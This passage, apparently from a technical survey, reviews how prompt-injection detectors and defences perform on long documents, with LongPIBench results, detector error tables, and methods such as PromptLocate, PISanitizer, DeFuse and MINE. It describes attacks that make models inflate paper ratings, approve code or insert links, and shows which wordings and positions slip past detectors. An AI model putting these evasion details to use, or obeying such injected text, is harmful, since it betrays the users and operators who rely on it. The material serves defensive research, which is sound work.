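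The most direct test of added text comes from Liu and colleagues in LongPIBench. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same and gave the model either the abstract, the abstract with two random sections, or the full paper. Apart from the undefended model, they tested defences including MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and PromptLocate, which uses DataSentinel to detect an injection and then tries to remove it. The figures are attack success rates:

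| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The full-paper row needs correcting because its figures match the averages over all four LongPIBench tasks, which also include résumés, emails and code. In the main results, the figures for papers alone are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign. The effect of length may therefore be larger than the table suggests.

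The test doesn't show why the defences got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or that it may shift the positions of the two instructions and so change how much each influences the model. They say that telling these causes apart would require examining the model's attention or internal representations. MetaSecAlign isn't a detector, so its failure shows that length can weaken a model's resistance to injections but doesn't show that a detector's internal signal fades in the same way.

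### The cost of scanning everything

The number of pieces grows in proportion to the length of a document. Small detectors can still process long documents quickly. DeFuse took an average of 0.43 milliseconds for a 20-word document and 9.8 milliseconds for one of 2,000 words. In the same study, Prompt Guard 2 took 31 milliseconds for texts with a median length of 37 words. It would therefore take at least 0.6 seconds to process twenty pieces one after another, and probably longer, because each piece would contain up to 512 tokens.

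Encoding a text in pieces can also take less computation than running the same encoder once over the whole text. With full attention, the encoder compares every token with every other, so 10,000 tokens make 100 million pairs. Twenty pieces of 512 tokens make about 5.2 million. Running the pieces in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Language-model judges are much slower. PromptSleuth averages 13.6 seconds per check with GPT-5-mini, so checking 20 pieces in sequence would take about four and a half minutes. A judge can instead read a long document in a single call, but the surrounding text may then affect its verdict.

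PromptLocate caused the largest measured slowdown. On clean long inputs, Geng and colleagues found that producing an answer took an average of 761 seconds with PromptLocate, compared with 9.6 seconds without a defence. PromptLocate has to classify many segments to find an injected passage, and it searched every clean input for injections that weren't there because DataSentinel had flagged them all.

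An application that runs an open model could avoid some of this work by reusing activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals for low-compute misuse detectors of this kind, which don't need a second language model to process the full text. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, PIShield took 139 milliseconds per short document when it had to run its own model, but 0.6 milliseconds when it could share the application's.

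## Tests on long documents in 2026

Liu and colleagues released LongPIBench in August 2026 and used it to test nine detectors on papers, résumés, emails and code, with thousands to tens of thousands of tokens per document. No detector did well on all four kinds of document, and four of the nine gave nearly every document the same verdict. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to length, but other tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that length is only part of the cause, because some of the same detectors fail just as badly on a single paragraph.

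### The documents and the attack

| Task | The model's job | The attacker's goal | Source of the real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | List strengths and weaknesses, give a rating | A rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 | Rejected submissions to ICLR 2024 |
| Résumé screening | Compare a candidate with a job description | A verdict of "qualified" | The careers site livecareer.com |
| Email summary | Summarise a thread and draft a reply | A link of the attacker's choice in the summary | Enron's company email |
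| Code review | Comment on a change and decide whether to approve it | Approval | GitHub pull requests |

Each task also has 100 synthetic documents, which GPT-5 wrote in stages to keep the long texts coherent. With 100 documents, the 95% confidence interval around a rate can extend almost 10 percentage points either way, so a small difference between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

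The main attack is a message that claims to come from someone in authority, such as a conference's organisers or a senior engineer. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% on emails and 87% on code, while the best of five older handwritten attacks reached 25% and 34%. It also worked on newer models. Its ASR on GPT-5.6 averaged 61% across the four tasks, while the model gave the attacker's preferred answer 8% of the time without an injection.

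The injection's position mattered most in code review. It succeeded 53% of the time on the first line of the code and 87% of the time on the last. Changing the document's template made less difference.

### How the nine detectors did

Liu and colleagues ran the detectors only against the authority message. Each cell gives the false positive rate (FPR), then the false negative rate (FNR), on the synthetic documents:

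| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| DataSentinel | 100%, 0% | 99%, 0% | 77%, 14% | 54%, 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75%, 0% | 41%, 0% | 95%, 0% | 73%, 5% |
| Attention Tracker | 43%, 3% | 35%, 0% | 43%, 21% | 23%, 19% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 4%, 62% | 0%, 42% | 1%, 98% | 0%, 37% |
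| PIShield | 0%, 34% | 0%, 45% | 0%, 85% | 0%, 13% |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Embedding classifier | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

A program that flagged 75% of documents at random would catch 75% of the injections, so recall minus FPR is a fairer measure than the FNR alone. For Prompt Guard 2, the difference is 25 percentage points on papers and 5 on emails. For PIShield, it is 66 points on papers, 87 on code and 15 on emails.

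PIShield has the best results in the table. It flagged none of the 400 clean documents, which suggests a true FPR below 1% on similar texts. But it missed more than a third of the injected papers, far more than the 1.4% average its developers had measured. Misuse of the software is unlikely to explain the gap, since members of the LongPIBench team helped develop PIShield and DataSentinel.

Emails were hardest for PIShield and Prompt Guard 1. Office email is full of requests from managers and IT staff, so a message that claims authority may look normal there.

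The real documents produced much the same pattern. Known-answer detection, Protect AI's detector and the embedding classifier got exactly the same scores as before, and the DistilBERT classifier changed only by missing 3% of the emails. The others moved somewhat more:

| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 100%, 0% | 94%, 0% | 85%, 7% | 63%, 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 68%, 0% | 49%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 46%, 0% |
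| Attention Tracker | 53%, 9% | 27%, 0% | 31%, 50% | 17%, 30% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2%, 56% | 0%, 33% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 45% |
| PIShield | 0%, 42% | 0%, 74% | 0%, 67% | 0%, 18% |

The researchers planted the injections in these real documents, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied injections by actual job applicants in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They tested three detectors on 10,000 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ, including 100 in which the applicants had hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87% of those 100, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct, which means it also flagged over 90% of the clean résumés. Prompt Guard caught 5% and PromptArmor 7%, with about half a dozen false alarms each.

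Those two low figures are weak evidence of how document length affects detection. In the full collection, more than 90% of the résumés with hidden text contained no instruction, just extra skills or invented experience. Such text arguably isn't a prompt injection, and a detector that looks for instructions can't be expected to find it. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by comparing the text that software extracts from a résumé with what a person sees on the page.

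### Cutting the documents into pieces

The detectors in LongPIBench's main test appear to have received each document whole. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues split documents into pieces of different sizes, but no size gave a good balance of errors. For most detectors, smaller pieces led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, and larger pieces did the opposite.

Misses may have fallen partly because false alarms rose, since a false alarm in an injected document counts as a catch. One could measure this effect by resetting the threshold for each size so that the detector flags, say, 1% of clean documents, and then comparing the misses. LongPIBench doesn't report this comparison or an AUC, which would show whether a better threshold exists.

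### How much of the failure comes from length

In LongPIBench's one controlled test of length, the attack success rate under PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign 8B rose sharply as the model received more of the same paper. This is good evidence that length weakens prevention and removal, but the test didn't measure any detector's error rate.

The attacks that succeeded against PromptLocate on full papers may have survived its search and removal steps rather than escaped detection. PromptLocate uses DataSentinel for detection, and DataSentinel missed none of the injected papers.

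SecInfer, a defence that uses extra computation while the model answers, failed in the same control. Its ASR was 0% on the older Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark but 92% in LongPIBench with the abstract alone. An abstract is short, so the new task or attack must have defeated SecInfer, rather than the document's length.

(The prevention results also contain an inconsistency. Without a defence, the success rates under attack match those reported elsewhere for Qwen3-8B, while the rates without an attack match Llama-3.1-8B, the model supposedly used for both. This doesn't affect the detector table.)

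In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) ran a larger paired test, in which a language model expanded each of 694 short question-answering passages to about 4,000 words on the same topic without changing the sentence that contained the answer. The effect of length depended on the defence. With Llama-3.1-70B, two kinds of warning against injected instructions had average ASRs of 43% and 51% on the short passages and about 80% on the long ones. Repeating the user's request after the passage gave a slightly lower ASR on the long passages (25%) than on the short ones (29%).

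Phan and colleagues also tested a detector trained on labelled attacks, together with a step that removes what it finds. This combination kept the ASR at 0% for both lengths. Under the plainest attack, the model still answered 87% of questions on the long passages correctly and 89% on the short ones, so the removal had left most of the useful text in place. Accuracy was much lower under an attack that leads up to its instruction through a conversation, but it was 20% on the long passages and 4% on the short ones, so length was not the main difficulty.

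#### The same detectors on short text

For the detectors themselves, the closest comparison comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, who tested several of the same methods on comments, emails, captions and other short pieces of web text. (Two of them also worked on LongPIBench.) Each cell again gives the FPR, then the FNR:

| Detector | Short web texts | LongPIBench, synthetic and real |
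|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0.1%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| DataSentinel | 1.1%, 82% | 54–100%, 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4%, 91% | 41–100%, 0–5% |
| Embedding classifier | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

Document length is not needed to explain why the embedding and DistilBERT classifiers failed in LongPIBench. The embedding classifier missed every injection in both tests. Liu left what seems to be the same DistilBERT model out of the comparison of fifteen detectors because it flagged every clean passage from software documentation, and those passages had only 80 to 220 words.

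Known-answer detection and DataSentinel went from almost no false alarms to a great many. Length is a plausible cause, but the two tests also used different kinds of text and different attacks. About 40% of the injected web texts contained no explicit instruction, which partly explains the high miss rates in the middle column.

#### Attacks alone and inside a contract

A single attack scored both with and without its host document would separate length from wording better. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, did this with eleven detectors and legal contracts that had a median length of about 6,400 tokens. Four of their attacks read like typical prompt injections, and five read like contract clauses. Most of the detectors scored the contracts in pieces of 512 tokens. The third column covers only attacks that the detector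 flagged when they stood alone, and only contracts that it had not flagged when clean:

| Detector | Typical attacks flagged alone | Of those, flagged inside a contract | Clause-like attacks flagged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0 of 5 |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 1 of 5 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2 of 5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0 of 5 |

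The surrounding text hid many of the typical attacks, and it hid nearly all of them from the first version of Protect AI's detector. This happened within a single 512-token piece, so a contract ten times as long wouldn't hide the attack any better from a detector that reads one piece at a time.

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the five clause-like attacks even with no contract around them, so their wording alone was enough to evade it. The authority message in LongPIBench is also unlike the blunt commands in most training data, so some of the misses there may have the same cause. Testing the message by itself would have shown how many.

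### Why Prompt Guard 2 flags so much here

Prompt Guard 2 usually misses injections rather than raising false alarms. Biswas found that the larger version missed most mild instructions in short documents, and Liu found almost no false alarms on the output of agents' tools. On contracts about as long as a short paper, Heimann and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.0% in their company's own collection and 0.2% in a public one. In LongPIBench, however, Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 100% of the clean documents.

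The number of pieces can't explain this. Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser yields about 18 pieces per contract in the company's collection, so an FPR of 1.0% per contract corresponds to roughly 0.06% per piece if the pieces are independent. To flag 75% of papers with 20 pieces each, the FPR per piece would have to be 6.7%, more than 100 times as high.

Subject matter is a better candidate, at least for some documents. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote or discuss attacks. But résumés and office emails don't usually do that. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged every clean Enron email in LongPIBench, yet it flagged only 0.1% of all Liu's ordinary texts, which included about 2,500 passages from a collection of Enron business emails.

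The remaining explanation is how the detector was run. It may have used a very low threshold. In the tests by Biswas, a threshold of 0.004 made the larger model flag 14.5% of short clean documents, and at that rate per piece it would flag about 96% of documents with 20 pieces. But LongPIBench appears to use the detectors' preset thresholds, which makes this less likely. The model may instead have received whole documents in one pass. Meta built it for 512 tokens, so its scores on longer inputs are hard to predict.

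Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of the clean papers and all of the injected ones, so it must have read the injection in some of them, and truncation does not explain its results. Protect AI's detector passed every document, which is what would happen if it read only the first 512 tokens. When Heimann and colleagues ran version 2 of that detector on every piece of a contract, it flagged 61% of the clean contracts in one collection and 43% in the other. Running both detectors piece by piece on LongPIBench's documents, at a threshold of 0.5, would probably settle whether truncation explains each detector's results.

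### Perplexity filters and stronger judges

LongPIBench includes no perplexity filter. A filter would probably have missed the authority message, which is ordinary English, but it might have caught the optimised strings that Liu and colleagues also tried as attacks. Those strings succeeded at least as often as the authority message on every task, and none of the nine detectors was tested on them.

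The more serious gap is that no frontier model served as a judge. Heimann and colleagues tested two Claude models, which read the contracts in pieces of 512 tokens and looked for text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Opus 4.8 scored every injected contract above its clean original and raised no false alarms. The cheaper Haiku 4.5 caught 90% of the injections in the company's contracts. Its false positive rate was 1.7% on those contracts and 5% on the public ones.

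These false positive rates are less certain than they look. They are described as covering all 1,193 contracts, but 1.67% is one contract in 60 and 5.00% is three in 60. If the judges checked only 60 clean contracts per collection, Opus's true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

Haiku also flagged at least 80% of the contracts containing a harmless request for any AI reviewer to include the agreement's date. Opus flagged none of those, so having Opus check Haiku's flags removed these false alarms. This cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. Contracts may be an easy case for Opus because they rarely contain text addressed to a machine. In the web-page tests by Chen and colleagues, the newer Opus 5.5 missed at least a fifth of the injections.

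## Methods built for long documents, 2025 to 2026

Most detectors in LongPIBench classified each document as a whole and were often wrong. Four newer methods work on passages instead. PromptLocate and PISanitizer delete passages that look injected, DeFuse scores every short stretch of text, and MINE keeps only the passages relevant to the user's question.

### PromptLocate: finding the injection after a flag

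When a detector flags a 30-page report, the operator still doesn't know where the injection is. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, built a program that looks for the injected words, so that the application can delete them and use the rest. It works as follows:

1. Cut each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have embeddings with a cosine similarity below zero. In one test the pieces averaged 11 words.
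2. Find the shortest opening stretch of the document that a version of DataSentinel flags. The last piece of that stretch should contain an injected instruction, so delete it. Repeat until DataSentinel passes what is left.
3. Look after each deleted instruction for data that belongs to it, such as a sentence the attacker wants the model to classify. DataSentinel can't find this data because it contains no instruction.

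The search in step 2 halves the range each time, so it takes about ten checks to find one instruction among 1,000 pieces.

For step 3, PromptLocate uses GPT-2 to compute

log *P*(later text | earlier text) − log *P*(later text | earlier text and suspect pieces)

A positive result means the suspect pieces make the rest of the document less predictable. PromptLocate deletes them if DataSentinel also finds no injection in the remaining text.

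Checking opening stretches of text works much better than checking single pieces, which may hold only part of an instruction. DataSentinel missed 81% of the injected pieces when it checked them one at a time, and a version retrained on fragments missed 63%. Jia and colleagues also tested an injection split across three of ten product reviews. The retrained detector had a false positive rate of 44% and a false negative rate of 32% when it checked each review separately. PromptLocate, which searched the reviews in stretches, had rates of 1% and 2%.

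Search and removal run only if the detector flags the document. Otherwise, the application sends it on unchanged. If the detector catches 60% of injections, even perfect removal stops only 60%. Running the search on every document wouldn't help much, because the search stops as soon as its own version of DataSentinel passes the text. Jia and colleagues found that removal made nearly all of the eight adaptive attacks they tried ineffective, but they assumed in every case that a detector had already flagged the text.

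A false alarm also does damage, because PromptLocate's search keeps deleting clean text until DataSentinel stops flagging what remains. In tests by Geng and colleagues, DataSentinel flagged every clean long document. On one task, matching a summary to one of 30 paragraphs, PromptLocate reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs from 100% to 27%.

PromptLocate stopped most attacks in those tests, with an attack success rate of at most 7%. In LongPIBench, which used a message claiming authority, the rate was 32% to 56%. On short texts, it took about 10 seconds to process 76 words and 22 seconds to process 356.

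### PISanitizer: deleting without a verdict on the document

PISanitizer prompts a small model to follow any instructions in the document and records which words the model attends to. If the document contains an injection, the model's attention should concentrate on it. The program stops the model after one token, so the model never carries out the injected instruction.

1. Give Llama 3.1 8B the document and the instruction to obey it, and generate one token.
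2. For each token in the document, average the attention it receives over the heads in each layer, and keep the highest of these averages.
3. Smooth these values along the text and find the peaks. Merge peaks that are close together, since an injection is usually one continuous passage.
4. Delete the passage with the highest value if that value exceeds 0.01.
5. Repeat until there is nothing to delete, up to five times.

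PISanitizer still has a threshold, but a mistake usually means losing a few words instead of the whole document. It also works with closed models, because the application's own model only receives the cleaned text. For example, the ASR fell from 68% to 0% when GPT-5 was writing code.

Geng and colleagues broke down their results on a question-answering task by length. The answer scores run from 0 to 1:

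| Document length | ASR, no defence | ASR, PISanitizer | Answer score under attack, PISanitizer | Answer score, no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 words | 66% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 words | 67% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Over 8,000 words | 66% | 1% | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Document length made almost no difference. Across six long-document tasks and six kinds of attack, the attack success rate never exceeded 4%. Cleaning a document took about 1.8 seconds.

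On clean documents in these tasks, PISanitizer deleted an average of 0.81 tokens, and the scores didn't change. But those documents contained few instructions that the task depended on. On AgentDojo, where an assistant may have to pay a bill according to the instructions on it, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 tasks PISanitizer affected depended on a legitimate instruction in the data. They suggest asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, or checking a suspect instruction against a security policy, instead of always deleting it.

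Like the detectors that read a model's attention or activations, PISanitizer should force an attacker to choose between evading it and controlling the model. Tests with six adaptive attacks support this, with success rates of 0% to 4%, though PISanitizer's developers designed the attacks themselves. Two of the attacks used an automated search to lower the attention that the injection received. The argument also assumes that the small model used for cleaning reacts to injections as the application's model does. An injection that works on the application's model but doesn't affect the small one could survive the cleaning.

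### DeFuse: the highest score in any short window

DeFuse converts each 15-word window into a vector with FastText, an older and very fast embedding method, and scores the vector with a linear classifier. Neither step uses a language model. The document's score is its highest window score.

The length test in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* also included 500 injected documents of each length, alongside the 500 clean ones. The last two columns show how many attacks it could catch without flagging any clean document, and how many clean documents it had to flag to catch every attack:

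| Words | AUC | Recall at 0% FPR | FPR at 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1.0000 | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 0.9997 | 98.2% | 13.0% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 96.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9986 | 95.4% | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 96.8% | 29.6% |

The AUC hardly changed, but the number of clean documents flagged when catching every attack rose from 1 in 500 to 148 in 500. The AUC compares every injected document with every clean one, for 250,000 pairs at each length. If a single injected document scores below 148 clean ones, only 148 pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUC falls by 0.0006. But an operator who wants to catch that document must set the threshold low enough to flag all 148 clean ones.

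The last column therefore depends on the single hardest attack at each length, which may be why it dips at 500 words.

#### Thresholds that change with length

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* sets a higher threshold for longer documents. It starts from the formula for many independent pieces, which gives the FPR allowed per window. An FPR of 5% per document allows about 0.28% per window in a clean 100-word document and about 0.013% in a clean 2,000-word document. The threshold for each length is the score that this share of clean windows exceeds.

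An operator can instead set the threshold using whole clean documents of similar length. For a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold was 0.8985 on Enron emails cut to 100 words and 0.9379 on complete emails.

This fails when too many clean texts score close to the maximum. When the researchers retrained DeFuse and ran it on the tool outputs of simulated agents, 4.5% of the clean outputs scored 0.9999 or more, so they couldn't set a threshold for an FPR of 1%. The nearest usable threshold had an FPR of 0.1% and lowered the ASR only from 34.3% to 25.8%. Allowing an FPR of 5% lowered the ASR to 3.0%.

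#### One kind of attack and one collection of emails

DeFuse looks only for instructions that wait for a later event, so its developers intend it to run after an ordinary injection detector. They generated its training and test attacks from a fixed stock of sentence patterns, conditions and goals. When they trained DeFuse on 70% of this stock and tested it on the rest, inside 100-word emails, the AUC averaged 0.977 and recall was 88% at an FPR of 4.7%. Unfamiliar wording lowered the AUC more than making the documents 100 times longer had. They did not test an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection.

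All the documents in the length test came from Hillary Clinton's emails, which the researchers pooled and cut into slices, so a 2,000-word document could be several emails run together. The injection was always in the middle of the document. On the much longer government reports, the AUC was still 0.994.

### MINE: keeping what the question needs

MINE selects the passages most useful for answering the user's question and drops the rest, without looking for attacks. This relies on the assumption that an injection is about something other than the question. The selection depends on two quantities.

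Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. MINE estimates it from *r*, the cosine similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the selected passages:

MI = −½ log(1 − *r*²)

This is zero when the two are unrelated and grows as they become more similar. The formula holds only under a simplifying assumption about how the embeddings are distributed, so in practice the result is a rescaled similarity score.

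Embedding variance measures how scattered the selected passages are. It is their average squared distance from their common centre, so it is small when they are all about the same thing. MINE looks for the selection with the highest value of

MI − 0.4 × variance

Suppose the question's vector is (1, 0) and the vectors of two relevant passages are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Selecting both passages gives a value of 0.34. Adding an injection at (0, 1) moves the average away from the question and increases the scatter, which lowers the value to 0.09.

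Trying every selection would take too long, so MINE starts with equal weights for all passages and adjusts them in 20 small steps. It then keeps the passages with the most weight, five from a short text and 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first. With the smallest model tested, removing the variance term raised the average ASR on short texts from 0.5% to 12.0%.

#### The same questions in short and long documents

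Phan and colleagues tested MINE on the 694 short passages and their 4,000-word expansions. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly, then the ASR. The results for fixed attacks are averages over five attack types. The adaptive attacker knew how MINE worked and all its settings.

| Defence | Short, fixed attacks | Long, fixed attacks | Short, adaptive attack | Long, adaptive attack |
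|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39%, 70% | 30%, 76% | 14%, 90% | 3%, 99% |
| Repeating the user's request | 68%, 29% | 70%, 25% | 80%, 16% | 59%, 40% |
| RAGDefender | 37%, 52% | 23%, 81% | 29%, 41% | 30%, 57% |
| MELON | 30%, 14% | 23%, 11% | 10%, 17% | 1%, 9% |
| Trained detector with removal | 69%, 0% | 72%, 0% | 6%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| MINE | 92%, 0.6% | 89%, 0.4% | 85%, 5% | 65%, 23% |

RAGDefender, which groups passages by similarity without considering the question, performed much worse on long documents. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and blocks the output if the model behaves the same way. It kept the ASR low but answered fewer questions than the undefended model. MINE did best on the fixed attacks at both lengths. Of the three defences that Phan and colleagues timed on long documents, it was the fastest because the model had less to read. It took about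 0.8 seconds per question, including the answer.

The adaptive attacker made injections resemble the document's topic, which makes them look relevant to MINE. That raised its ASR to 5% on short passages and 23% on long ones. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, since MINE kept 40 passages from a long document instead of five, giving an injection more chances to get through. The trained detector stopped every adaptive attack, but using it also lost most of the correct answers.

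The long documents also suited MINE, because Phan and colleagues kept only questions that a single sentence could answer and told the language model not to give away the answer in the text it added. A method that finds the relevant sentence can discard nearly everything else. A peer reviewer's chatbot has to assess the whole paper, so discarding most of it could ruin the review even if that also removed the injection. Phan and colleagues also warn that MINE may split code and tables badly because it relies on sentence punctuation.

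### How the four compare

| Method | What it assumes about the injection | Adaptive attacks by its developers | Longest inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate | It contains an instruction, and a detector has flagged the document | Eight, all after a successful detection | 356 words in its developers' timing test, tens of thousands of tokens in LongPIBench |
| PISanitizer | It contains an instruction that draws a model's attention | Six, with an ASR of up to 4% | Over 8,000 words |
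| DeFuse | It contains an instruction that waits for a later event | None | Government reports with a median of 6,690 words |
| MINE | It has little to do with the user's question | One, with an ASR of 23% on long documents | About 4,700 words |

The tests used different documents and attacks, so the results can't be used to rank all four methods. PISanitizer has the best evidence on long inputs, but most of that evidence comes from attacks that use blunt commands, and LongPIBench did not include PISanitizer. Both teams acknowledge that neither PISanitizer nor PromptLocate can be expected to remove a false statement that contains no instruction.

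All four methods could mishandle the polite request on the page of headphone reviews. If the user asks which pair to buy, a sentence recommending one pair is highly relevant, so MINE would probably keep it. DeFuse would probably let it through because the sentence contains no condition. PromptLocate would act only if a detector had flagged the page. PISanitizer might delete the sentence, but it might also delete a real customer's advice to buy the same pair.
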